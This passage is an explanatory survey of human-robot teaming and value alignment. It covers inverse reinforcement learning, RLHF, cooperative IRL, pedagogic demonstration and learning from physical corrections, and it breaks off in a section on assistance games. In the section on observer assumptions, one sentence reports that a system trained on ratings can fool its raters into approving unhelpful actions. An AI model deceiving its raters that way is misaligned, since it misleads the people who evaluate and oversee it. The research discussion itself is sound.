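# Human-robot teaming and how it changes robot learning and alignment

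## The human as demonstrator, labeller and partner

Human-robot teaming is the study and design of systems in which people and robots share a task and a goal. The robot may be a physical machine, such as an arm that passes parts to an assembly worker, or a software agent, such as a program that helps a player build a house in a video game. These systems are usually intended for factories, homes, hospitals and space missions, and the field draws on robotics, machine learning, psychology and research on human teams.

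Human-robot teaming also bears on how a machine learns a task from people and on alignment, the problem of making it pursue what people want. Most methods for either problem place the human outside the task. A person shows the robot what to do, or judges what it did, and the robot later works alone. But a teammate's actions change the value of the robot's actions, and the robot's actions change what she does next.

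### One kitchen, three arrangements

A robot might have to learn to clear a kitchen after dinner the way one person, Ana, likes it, with leftovers in the fridge, plates in the dishwasher, and good knives in the sink for hand-washing.

Ana could demonstrate the task by clearing the kitchen herself, or by steering the robot's arms by remote control, while the robot records each situation and the action that followed. The robot needs a policy, a rule that determines what it does in each situation. Behaviour cloning produces one by fitting a function to the recorded pairs, so that when the robot sees a dirty plate, it copies the movement that followed such a sight in the recordings. The policy does not represent why the plate goes where it goes.

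Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) goes after the why. It looks for a reward function, a numerical statement of how good each outcome or action is, and it works backward from behaviour to the reward function that would explain it. If Ana carries a knife past the open dishwasher to the sink, a reward function that counts only speed fits badly, and one that penalises knives in the dishwasher fits well. The inference needs an assumption about how people choose. The simplest is that Ana always does what is best by her own lights. A softer version lets her make mistakes, with costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones:

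$$P(a \mid s, \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, a; \theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for Ana's preferences, $Q$ is the total reward she can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random. Bayes' rule then turns the observed actions into a probability for each candidate $\theta$. Usually many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so the algorithm needs another rule for choosing among them. Even if it infers the right one, the robot should not simply adopt that reward function as its own. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a robot which watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to get coffee for her, not to want coffee itself.

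Or Ana could stay at the table and label the robot's attempts, scoring each one or saying which of two she prefers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a program fits a reward function to such judgments and then adjusts the policy until it earns a high reward. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes RLHF as the last stage of the dominant method for training general AI assistants, where the attempts are written responses. An older version uses the ratings directly as the reward, without fitting a function to them. In one arm of an experiment in *Human-Robot Cross-Training* (Nikolaidis and Shah, 2013), people rated each action of a drilling robot as good, neutral or bad, and the robot learned from those ratings in this way.

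In the partner arrangement, Ana helps clear the kitchen, scraping plates while the robot loads them. This is a common-payoff game, in which two players choose their own actions and receive the same score. At each step Ana takes an action $a^H$ and the robot an action $a^R$, the kitchen moves from state $s$ to a new state that depends on both actions, and both players receive the reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. If only Ana knows $\theta$ at the start, the game is an assistance game.

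Since the robot cannot see $\theta$, it keeps a belief, a probability distribution over what it cannot see. It may put 70 percent on "the wok needs hand-washing" and revise the figure when Ana reaches for the wok. A decision problem in which an agent acts over time without seeing the full state is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A best response is the policy that does best against a given policy of the other player. If Ana always rinses a plate and holds it out, the robot's best response is to wait by the dishwasher; if she leaves plates in the sink, it is to fetch them. In the notation of Laidlaw and colleagues, the pair's joint return is

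$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big]$$

where $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the two policies and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The best response to a fixed $\pi_H$ is the $\pi_R$ that makes $J$ as large as possible, and finding it amounts to solving a POMDP with the robot as the only agent.

### What the observer arrangements take for granted

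When Ana demonstrates or labels, she is an observer, a human outside the task the robot is learning. The methods then assume that she is a fixed source of data, who would give the same demonstrations or apply the same standard whatever the robot did. They also assume that nothing she does in the kitchen counts towards the robot's score. Her ratings supply that score, but they are supposed to measure what the robot did.

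These are idealisations even when the person only observes. Laidlaw and colleagues note that a system can fool its raters into approving unhelpful actions, which gives it an incentive to deceive. Gombolay, in *Human-Robot Alignment through Interactivity and Interpretability*, objects that researchers treat people as "oracles", and cites evidence that people can get worse at teaching a robot when they can only watch it try. The idealisations are still often close enough to be useful while Ana is at the table, but their errors matter once she is at the sink beside the robot.

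Ana behaves differently when she works with a robot. Alone, she stacks plates by the sink to load later, but with a robot at the dishwasher she hands them over and stops when its arm crosses her path. A program that assumes she is working alone will try to explain the stop by a reward for standing still. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show formally that classic inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the best response to a human who acts "in isolation as if no robot exists". People have good reason to take the robot into account. In a simulated cooking task in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), human and robot made the right recipe about 94 percent of the time when the simulated human chose actions that would inform the robot, and about 70 percent when it acted as if alone. Both figures average over several assumptions the robot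 might make about the human.

The score now depends on both the robot and Ana. The robot can load the top rack flawlessly and still score badly because Ana is standing there with plates for the bottom one. It can also score well by doing nothing while Ana cleans the kitchen. This makes learning by trial and error harder. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a software assistant to help a simulated human build houses in a Minecraft-like game, without telling it which house the human had in mind. With a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the assistant contributed about 0 percent of the finished house, and the simulated human needed 203 building actions, compared with 200 when it built alone. Laidlaw and colleagues believe the assistant learned to build almost nothing because the shared reward was too noisy. The reward varied with the human's actions, which the assistant could influence only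 indirectly, and early in training almost any block the assistant placed was wrong.

The data Ana provides isn't fixed, because a robot that acts alongside her partly determines what it observes. If it always takes the pans first, it never finds out what she would have done with them. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) studies a learner that influences which observations it collects by interacting with the other agent. Ana may also be changing independently of the robot, for example as she finds out what she likes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulates people who are still learning which options they prefer. Most of them did better with help designed for a learner, but help that treated their choices as noisy signs of settled preferences could leave them worse off than no help.

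People's intentions at home seem to vary more than those of simulated humans. In *COOPERA* (2025), a study of long-term household assistance, participants recorded what they intended to do each hour through a day, and their intentions changed with plans, mood and weather more than the simulated humans' did. The same participants' intentions were more regular in a short live session with the robot, apparently because they were recalling a typical week instead of living through a day. A laboratory session can therefore make a person's intentions look more fixed than they are at home.

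### Recording the pair instead of the robot

An obvious fix is to keep training robots by imitation but include a person in the recordings. Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) did this at scale in *HABIT*. They observe that the large datasets behind current robot policies show a robot alone in its workspace, and so cannot teach it to hand over a tool, since nobody is there to receive it. Their dataset contains 10,563 episodes, about 164 hours in total, each showing a remotely controlled two-armed robot sharing its workspace with a person. They trained two existing vision-language-action models (neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements) either on these data or on matched recordings of the same tasks without the person.

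Having a person in the recordings helped most when human and robot reached into the same space and the robot had to give way. It made little difference when the robot only had to pick out a donut that the written instruction already identified. Each result rests on 20 trials with one evaluator, and the data come from ten people in one room, so the sizes of the gains may not generalize, but their direction was the same for both models.

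The human's presence during data collection was not enough by itself. In an early version, the remote operators froze when the human came near, and the trained robot often collided with her. It learned to retreat only after the operators consistently retreated themselves. In another early version, the human pointed at the target immediately after giving the instruction, and the robot learned to start before she pointed. Song and colleagues fixed this by varying the wait before the gesture. The resulting policy held still for up to four minutes, although no wait in the data exceeded 30 seconds.

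Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Assist*, traced a similar fault to imitation itself. Policies of this type output a short sequence of future actions at once, in their case 16 steps at 10 steps a second. In a recorded demonstration, a sequence may start while the person is still busy with a bolt and end with the arm already moving to hand over the screwdriver. The policy copies the whole sequence, so the robot sets off before the person is ready. Replanning more often makes this rarer but can make the motion worse. In a study with 16 participants, a correction applied while the robot ran, without retraining, led to faster work and fewer failures than more frequent replanning.

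The repair is also limited in principle, because copying from recordings of a pair, or computing a best response to a fixed human policy, treats Ana as part of the environment. Her policy can still react to the state, so she can step around a robot that blocks the sink, but the policy itself can't change. She can't, for example, notice that the robot is slow with glasses and take them over for good. Earlier models also treated the human this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead make her a second decision-maker, because only then does the model give her a reason to teach. The simpler treatment may be adequate for a robot that passes screwdrivers for an afternoon, but it looks much weaker for one that shares a kitchen for a year.

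### Two senses of "alignment"

In AI research, "alignment" usually means value alignment, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define as the problem of getting a robot's actions to help maximize value for the humans around it. Researchers who study teams focus instead on whether the members agree about the task, their roles and one another's abilities. Psychologists call such agreement a shared mental model. Nikolaidis and Shah adopt a definition that includes knowledge of "who should do what at particular points in time". To measure it, they propose asking the person to write down what the robot should do at each step, then computing the fraction of steps on which the robot's policy matches the person's answer. They cite earlier research in which human teams with similar mental models did better than teams whose models were more accurate but less alike.

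Either kind of alignment can exist without the other. A robot may know Ana's preferences exactly and still reach for the same pan as her at the same moment, because each thought the pans were their own job. Or the two may coordinate perfectly while the robot puts her good knives in the dishwasher against her wishes. Both failures lower the joint score, so the score alone can't be used to tell them apart. Better information about $\theta$ would help with the knives, but avoiding the clash over the pan requires a settled division of labour, which more evidence about Ana's preferences might never supply. Below, "value alignment" has the meaning given here, and "shared understanding" refers to the team sense. Gombolay adds "behaviour alignment", for a robot that acts as the person would want it to act, whatever the outcome. This still involves matching the robot to the human, so it is closer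 to value alignment than to shared understanding.

### Where the partner view came from

The idea of the robot as a partner came out of teleoperation, the remote control of vehicles, and is older than most of the learning methods above. In *Collaborative Control*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur (1999) proposed that the human should not always be "in charge" and that the robot should work as a peer and make requests of her. Their system treated the human as an imprecise, limited source of information, like its other noisy modules. In *Collaboration, Dialogue, and Human-Robot Interaction*, they describe a test in which a cardboard cat stood in a mobile robot's path. When its sonar registered an obstacle, the robot stopped, sent the operator a camera image and asked whether it could drive through, then drove on after she said yes.

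The partnership consisted of dialogue between the human and the robot. The robot chose its questions according to whether the user was a novice, a scientist or an expert, but the designers set these profiles in advance and they did not change with use. Fong and colleagues recognised the difficulty, writing that each partner needs an accurate model of what the other can do and how the other will go about it.

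By the 2010s robots were learning from people, and critics turned to how they learned. Nikolaidis and Shah objected that learning from demonstration transfers skill only from human to robot, when a team needs both sides to adapt. They added that teaching a robot through ratings and guidance is nothing like how human teams train together. They proposed cross-training, in which human and robot swap roles. In 2024 Gombolay found that learning frameworks were still typically one-way, and Gervasio, Sequeira and colleagues (2025), in *AI as Collaborative Partner*, wrote that in much human-AI teaming people supervise agents that follow orders, on tasks split so that neither side depends much on the other.

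## What a partner's actions reveal about the goal

A person working beside a robot shows what she wants through her actions, and she shows more when she is trying to. Ana might wash the wok first because it was nearest. Or she might wash it first, slowly and in front of the robot's camera, to teach the robot that woks don't go in the dishwasher. The robot needs to tell these cases apart to avoid learning something false from the first or too little from the second. This section starts with the assistance game because it gives the human a reason to teach.

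### The game, and why a belief is enough

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who call the game cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), define it by a tuple:

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of world states, such as all the arrangements of dishes in the kitchen. $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions open to the human and the robot, and $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ is the probability that their two actions lead from state $s$ to state $s'$. $\Theta$ is the set of possible preferences, and $R$ and $\gamma$ are the shared reward and the discount, as before. $P_0$ is a probability distribution from which the starting state and $\theta$ are drawn. Only the human sees $\theta$, but both know $P_0$, so the robot starts with a prior over $\theta$. They then both see the state and each other's actions. $\theta$ stays fixed throughout, which is a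 simplification, since people's intentions shifted with mood and weather in *COOPERA*.

The human teaches and the robot learns because they share the same reward, and the robot obtains more of it when it knows $\theta$. This definition includes no separate reward for teaching or learning.

A policy could depend on everything that has happened so far, which would make good policies very hard to find. When two agents each see things the other doesn't, each has to reason about what the other may have seen, and general algorithms for such problems take doubly exponential time. The assistance game is easier because the only hidden information is $\theta$, which the human knows from the start.

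One can therefore imagine a coordinator who sees exactly what the robot sees and, before each step, gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "rinse the wok if you want it washed by hand, otherwise pass it over". The coordinator faces an ordinary POMDP with $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that every pair of policies in the game has a counterpart in this POMDP with the same return. In a POMDP, the current belief contains all the past information needed for the next decision, so some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state, the robot's belief about $\theta$ and, for the human, $\theta$ itself. The robot doesn't need to remember how it came to think that the wok needs hand-washing. The human does need to keep track of what the robot believes, because her best action depends on it.

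The coordinator is a simplifying assumption. The optimal pair of policies is the best that the human and robot could do if they agreed on both policies before the human learned $\theta$, but nobody can set Ana's policy for her. There may also be several optimal pairs, and a human policy from one can work badly with a robot policy from another. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open how two independent agents would arrive at matching policies.

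### Paperclips and staples

In the smallest example, a human and a robot make office supplies, and each moves once. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two items: two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. At the start, the robot considers every value of $\theta$ equally likely.

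The robot will learn nothing further, and the reward is linear in $\theta$, so it should act as if $\theta$ were equal to the mean of its belief, $m$. Ninety staples are then worth $90(1-m)$, ninety paperclips are worth $90m$, and the mixed batch is worth 50 regardless of $m$. The robot should therefore choose the mixed batch when $m$ is between $4/9$ and $5/9$.

Classic inverse reinforcement learning assumes an expert demonstrator who maximises the reward from her own move. She makes two staples if $\theta$ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. She has no reason to make one of each unless $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. If a robot that expects such a demonstrator sees her make two staples, it infers that $\theta$ is below 0.5. The mean of that belief is 0.25, so the robot makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that $\theta = 0.5$ and makes 50 of each.

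Now suppose the human knows how the robot will respond. Two staples from her lead to 90 from the robot, for a total of $92(1-\theta)$. One of each leads to the mixed batch, for a total of $1 + 50 = 51$. She is indifferent when

$$92(1-\theta) = 51, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \tfrac{41}{92} \approx 0.446.$$

By symmetry, the threshold on the paperclip side is $51/92$, or about 0.554. Between the two thresholds she does better to make one of each, which an expert would do only at the midpoint. At $\theta = 0.49$ her options come out like this:

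| Human makes | Her move earns | Robot then makes | Its move earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

The expert's choice is two staples. Making one of each instead lowers her immediate reward by 0.02 but raises the total by 4.08, because the robot no longer mistakes a slight preference for a strong one.

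The arrangement is stable because the robot's best replies don't change once the human behaves this way. If the human makes two staples, $\theta$ is below $41/92$, with a mean of about 0.22, and the robot's best reply is still 90 staples. The human now makes one of each for any $\theta$ in the middle band, whose mean is 0.5, so the mixed batch is still the robot's best reply. This example proves the general theorem that in some games, the human's best response to a robot that expects expert demonstrations is to give a different kind of demonstration.

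The theorem doesn't establish how much teaching helps, and in this example the average gain is small. Under the uniform prior, $\theta$ falls in the middle band about 11 percent of the time, and teaching raises the expected total from 69 to about 69.3. The human also makes far fewer items than the robot, so she gives up little by teaching. If she made 40 items herself, she would lose more by giving up a profitable first move that misleads the robot.

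### Teaching in larger problems

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore tried a harder case in simulation. A program playing the human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the time. In the second half, the robot started from a random square and moved by itself. The reward at each square was a weighted sum of features, each strongest near a particular point on the map, and the robot had to infer the weights. An expert demonstrator heads for the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond where that spot is. An instructive demonstrator also visits the second-best area.

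To find instructive paths, they used an approximation:

$$\tau^H = \arg\max_{\tau}\; \phi(\tau)^\top \theta \;-\; \eta\, \lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ adds up the features along a path $\tau$, and $\phi_\theta$ is the total the robot would expect from someone with preferences $\theta$. The first term favours a rewarding path, the second penalises a path that would mislead the robot, and $\eta$ sets their relative importance. Across 500 random settings of the weights, with either 3 or 10 features, instructive paths led to lower regret, which is the reward lost when the robot acts on its inferred weights instead of the true ones. They also did better on two other measures of the robot's inference, by a wider margin with 3 features. The "human" in this test knew exactly which learning algorithm the robot was running, which few real people do.

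A follow-up varied $\beta$, how rational the robot assumes its demonstrator to be. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. If it expects perfect behaviour, the human can't signal exactly which preferences she holds, because many different preferences lead to the same best path. Regret was lowest at intermediate values of $\beta$. Allowing for some noise seems to help even when the demonstrator is careful, because small departures from the best path can then give the robot information about her preferences.

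This doesn't help much if we can solve the game for only a few possible goals. The coordinator has to pick a rule that assigns a human action to every possible $\theta$, and there are $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$ such rules. With three human actions and six recipes, there are 729 rules, and pairing each with one of three robot actions gives 2,187 combinations at every step. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues found a way to search over only the three robot actions.

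Their method relies on the order in which planning algorithms work, from the last step back to the first. When the algorithm reaches a given step, it already has the robot's continuation for each thing the human might do next. The human knows $\theta$, so for each $\theta$ the algorithm can simply compute her best action. Suppose a plan $\sigma$ has the robot take action $a^R$ now and follow the plan $v(a^H)$ after the human does $a^H$. If $s$ includes both the state of the kitchen and $\theta$, the value of the plan is

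$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\; \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s')$$

The maximum over $a^H$ replaces the search over rules, and Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal. Replacing the maximum with a weighted average allows for a human who makes mistakes, as long as her choices depend on how good each action is for her. With three recipes and two ingredients, the standard method took about 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. The standard method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one solved the problem with six in about a third of a second.

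The solutions contain teaching that nobody programmed. In one cooking game, the human wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes), and the robot starts by preparing meat. If she wants soup, she prepares tomatoes, the one ingredient that a sandwich doesn't need. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing for a turn. This would be a waste if she were alone, but preparing bread wouldn't reveal her goal, because both recipes use it. Waiting works as a signal only if the robot expects to be taught and so infers that she would have prepared tomatoes if she wanted soup.

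In the test that showed the advantage of an informative human over one who acts as if alone, Malik and colleagues also paired humans and robots that were not designed for each other. The simulated human's behavior mattered much more than the robot's assumptions about it. Success fell to 41 percent when the human who acted as if alone also made mistakes, while changing the robot's assumptions only moved the average success rate between 66 and 77 percent. A robot built for a rational human acting alone still got the recipe right every time when its partner was rational and teaching, so perhaps a robot can benefit from teaching it doesn't expect.

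### When the robot expects a lesson and gets none

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) proves a formal version of that suspicion. In the paper, a literal human simply pursues the goal, while a pedagogic human acts to teach the goal to a robot that assumes she is literal. A literal robot assumes the human is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes she is pedagogic.

In one example, a robot knows that walking on the pavement is allowed and has to learn whether walking on the grass is too. If grass is allowed, a literal human takes either route with equal probability, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. The robot starts at even odds and sees the human take the pavement. If it assumes she is literal, it lowers its probability that grass is allowed to one third. If it assumes she is pedagogic, it lowers the probability to zero,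 because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. But if she was only walking to the shop, the robot that assumed she was teaching is now certain that grass is forbidden, which may be false.

The general argument takes three steps. Let $H_0$ be the literal human and $R_0$ the robot's best response to her. Let $H_1$ be a human who does at least as well with $R_0$ as $H_0$ does, and $R_1$ the robot's best response to $H_1$. Write $U_{ij}$ for the payoff they share when human $H_i$ works with robot $R_j$. Then

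$$U_{11} \ge U_{10} \ge U_{00} \ge U_{01}$$

The first inequality holds because $R_1$ is the best response to $H_1$, the second because $H_1$ improves on $H_0$ when the robot is $R_0$, and the third because $R_0$ is the best response to $H_0$. In any common-payoff game, then, a pedagogic robot with a literal human does no better than any other pairing, including a literal robot with a pedagogic human. A designer who doesn't know which kind of human to expect therefore risks less with the literal robot. Some pairings can tie. In the paperclip game, both robots make the same batches, so a pedagogic human gets the full benefit of teaching with either one.

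Milli and Dragan then tested the ranking on data other researchers had collected from 60 people online. Each person moved through a grid with a goal worth 10 points and tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which makes eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for themselves. The others knew that a second person would watch their demonstration before playing a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. People who were teaching tended to visit several safe colours and loop over safe tiles.

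As the theorem predicts, pedagogic robots paired with literal people guessed the reward function less accurately than literal robots paired with people who were teaching. Unexpectedly, the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pedagogic robot when people were trying to teach. That difference was not statistically significant, but the theory predicts that the pedagogic robot should do better, and with simulated teachers it did. The fault therefore lay in the model of how people teach, even though it was a leading model from cognitive science and its settings were chosen to match these same demonstrations.

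Part of the explanation is that not everyone in the teaching group taught. The pedagogic model was the better description for only 70 percent of them. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with the same mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot would still have been ahead at 90 percent, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways that nobody has identified.

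A model that predicts people's behaviour better can be worse for inferring their goals. Milli and Dragan prove this with a small dataset that has two possible goals and three possible actions. The first action occurs only with goal 1 and the third only with goal 2, so the goal is in doubt only after the second action, which people with goal 2 took twice and people with goal 1 took once. Model A predicts the third action well but gives the second action the same probability under both goals, so a robot that sees the second action considers both goals equally likely. Model B badly underestimates how often the third action occurs, but this does no harm because the robot can still identify goal 2 from that action. After the second action, Model B favours goal 2, which is right two times out of three. Model A is the better predictor overall, so a designer who chose between them by predictive accuracy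 would get a robot that is worse at inferring goals.

This evidence is a limited guide to teams because the participants were teaching another person, not a robot, and they gave a demonstration instead of sharing a task in which a misunderstanding might come to light. Malik and colleagues did run a small pilot in which 12 people played their cooking game with a virtual robot. Each pair had two turns, too few for the human to finish a recipe alone. Across all the games, the robot that expected teaching had only a marginal advantage (p = 0.08). It was clearly better with five possible recipes, but no different with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it, but the experimenters had told them in advance which robot was the "student", so the ratings may partly reflect the label. Many said they had behaved the same way with both robots, and one said she chose ingredients to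 rule out wrong recipes as fast as possible.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Participants who had been told that their partner was a student, and who faced a hard choice of recipes, gave the pedagogic robot evidence it could use. For a robot that meets strangers, reading a person's actions literally seems the safer default.

### A push as evidence

Ana can also push the robot's arm down if it carries her mug so high that the mug would break if dropped. Robots have traditionally treated such a push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the arm behaves as if a spring tied it to its planned path. It yields while Ana pushes and returns to that path when she lets go, so she has to keep pushing until the mug reaches the table.

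Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argue that people usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong, so the push is evidence about $\theta$ as well as a force on the arm. They model the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the height of the mug, minus a penalty for the person's effort. The robot assumes that the better the resulting motion is by the person's standards, the more likely she is to apply a force. This is again a POMDP with $\theta$ hidden, and it is far too large to solve while the arm is moving.

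They simplified it in several ways. The robot keeps a single best estimate $\hat\theta$ in place of a full belief, and it never acts just to gather information. It also interprets each push as a request for a whole new path. If $\xi_R$ is the path it had planned, it spreads the push smoothly along the rest of that path to get $\xi_H$, the path it takes her to want. With $\Phi$ for the total of each feature along a path, the update is

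$$\hat\theta_{t+1} = \hat\theta_t + \alpha \big( \Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R) \big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how far one push can shift the estimate. Say the heights along the planned path add up to 12, Ana's push lowers the sum to 9, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and the robot has so far been indifferent to height. The weight on height becomes $0.1 \times (9 - 12) = -0.3$. Height now counts against a path, so the robot replans and keeps the mug low for the rest of the trip.

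The person's push also moves the robot's arm, but Bajcsy and colleagues have the robot use her force only as information, because a robot that planned on being pushed might leave part of the carrying to her.

Ten people tried the method on a real arm that began each task with the wrong objective. The arm tilted a cup, lifted it too high or carried it over a laptop. Compared with impedance control, learning from pushes reduced the force people used and the time they spent pushing, and brought the motion closer to the intended one. People rated the learning robot 5.1 out of 7 for understanding how they wanted the task done, and the impedance-controlled robot 1.7, but they didn't find the learning robot any more predictable. One participant said a hard push sometimes made the robot "fall into another mode". The robot's inference was fairly easy because the experimenters chose the objective,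 showed it to the participants beforehand, and told the robot which two features could matter.

With more features, the robot can learn preferences the person didn't mean to express, because the update rule changes the weight of every feature that the push affects. If Ana presses the mug down and happens to nudge it towards her laptop, the robot also learns that she likes the mug near the laptop. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) treat people's corrections as noisy and modify the learning to reduce these unintended lessons. The original method also treats each push as separate evidence, but a person may need several pushes to get the arm where she wants it, and the second may only make sense as a repair of the first. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) has the robot interpret the whole series together.

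In Milli and Dragan's terms, the robot Ana pushes is literal. It treats her pushes as attempts to fix its motion, made on the assumption that it will behave well once she lets go. It doesn't account for the possibility that she exaggerated them to teach it.

### What watching cannot settle

A literal robot still has the problem that many reward functions explain the same behaviour. A reward that is equal everywhere, for example, fits anything a person does. A robot partner can rule out reward functions in a way that an observer cannot, because its actions change what the human has to deal with. If the robot leaves the pans alone one evening and the plates the next, Ana's responses on the two evenings rule out different reward functions.

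Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, work out how far this can go. In their model the robot commits to a policy $\pi_R$ at the start of each episode, and the human sees it and responds with her own policy $\pi_H$. From her side, the robot's policy is part of the environment, so by choosing a policy the robot designs a world for her to act in. If her response is optimal, then no single action $b$ can be better than following $\pi_H$. For a candidate reward function $r$, that means

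$$\big(P_{\pi_R, \pi_H} - P_{\pi_R, b}\big)\, V \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } b, \qquad V = (I - \gamma P_{\pi_R, \pi_H})^{-1} r$$

where each $P$ is the table of probabilities for moving between states, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $V$ is the long-run value of each state. Any $r$ that violates the condition is out. Each new policy of the robot's brings new conditions, and a reward function has to satisfy all of them.

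The main theorem assumes that the robot can produce any transition probabilities for the human, that she responds optimally, and that the robot sees her whole policy. There is then a robot policy for which her response rules out every reward function except the true one, up to rescaling and adding a constant. Rescaling and adding a constant don't change which behaviour is best, unless the rescaling is by zero, which makes all rewards equal.

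No household robot has that much power, and Ana won't study its full policy beforehand. The policy that would reveal the reward function also depends on that function, so the robot can't choose it on the first evening. Under the same assumptions, it can guess the function and check within one episode whether the guess is right. Kleine Büning and colleagues call the assumption about the robot's power very strong, and note that the robot often doesn't need to identify the reward function fully, since a wrong one may still lead to the right behaviour.

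The practical algorithm needs less. After each episode, it picks a random reward function that fits all the observations so far, follows the best policy for it, and adds the human's response to the conditions the next guess must meet. It acts on its current guess and learns when that guess turns out to be wrong, without running experiments just to gather information.

They tested it in a maze where the robot could unlock two doors at a time. A simulated human moved a cart towards three prizes, and only she knew where they were. After a few episodes, the interactive learner lost much less reward than a standard learner that had seen her respond to only one robot policy. A version for a noisy human, which saw only her moves, had a similar advantage. The standard learner also improved with more demonstrations in the same maze, but far less than the interactive learner did with demonstrations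 in new mazes.

The variety of situations, rather than the partnership itself, made the goal easier to infer. Kleine Büning and colleagues suggest that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would also benefit from demonstrations in slightly altered environments. A robot that only observes would need someone to arrange these, whereas a robot working at the sink changes Ana's situation whatever it does. But Ana has to put up with the robot's wrong guesses while it learns.

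### Making people easier to learn from

Milli and Dragan ended by suggesting that if better assumptions about teachers are so hard to find, it may be more useful to build robots that people find easy to teach. Losey takes this approach in *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*, a more recent summary of five years of work by his group at Virginia Tech. He describes the examples people give as few, noisy, and often worse than the behaviour they want from the robot.

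Some of the group's work lets people tell the robot directly what it would otherwise have to infer. In work from 2025, a teacher demonstrating a coffee task can also use speech and physical markers to show that the cup and the coffee maker are the objects that matter. This partly solves the problem of a push that teaches the robot the wrong feature. The group also combines different kinds of input, such as demonstrations, corrections, rankings and sketches, by treating each one as a choice. The robot learns by comparing what the person did with what she could have done instead.

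Other work gives the teacher information about the learner. The group wrapped inflatable bags around a robot arm, so that someone guiding it by hand feels them under her fingers. Behind the display are several policies trained for the same task. Where they disagree about what to do next, the bags inflate, and she knows that this part needs another demonstration. To decide which signals to send, the group maximises a quantity from information theory. With $w$ for what the robot has learned so far and $\mathcal{H}$ for entropy, a measure of unpredictability, it is

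$$I(a^H; w \mid s) = \mathcal{H}(a^H \mid s) - \mathcal{H}(a^H \mid s, w)$$

This quantity is large when knowing what the robot has learned makes the teacher's next action much easier to predict. If she would teach the same way whatever the robot knew, the robot's signals aren't reaching her. In the assistance game, the human's best action also depends on the robot's belief. The theory lets her work out that belief for herself, but a real teacher may have to infer it from what she feels through the robot's arm.

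Losey reports that such feedback mostly improved trust and mutual understanding in the group's experiments. These are one laboratory's conclusions about its own systems. In the group's game-theoretic analysis, however, feedback was not worth the effort when it could barely improve performance or when the person struggled to understand it.

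## Helping before the goal is known

Questions and lessons take up a partner's time, and some kitchen work doesn't depend on what the robot has yet to learn. Someone has to ladle the leftover soup out of the pot whatever Ana wants done with it, so a robot working beside her can start ladling and find out her plans later.

### Learning first, or learning while helping

In reward learning, by contrast, the robot first settles on an estimate of Ana's preferences $\theta$ from demonstrations, ratings or answers, then computes the best policy for that estimate and carries it out. The LessWrong post *Post mortem ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, a retrospective on *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, describes a very naive version that alignment researchers once considered, which was to run inverse reinforcement learning on a vast record of human behaviour, such as the internet,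 to recover a reward function for human values, then train an AI to maximise it. People saw many problems with this plan, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed the assistance game partly in response.

In an assistance game, a single policy handles both learning the goal and acting on it. The policy maps everything the robot has seen so far to a next action, which may be scraping a plate or asking a question. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) argues that this allows three kinds of behaviour that the two-phase approach rules out. The robot can do preparatory work that is useful under several possible goals. It can ask only questions whose answers would change what it does next. It can also learn from the human's ordinary work on the task, without asking her for a demonstration.

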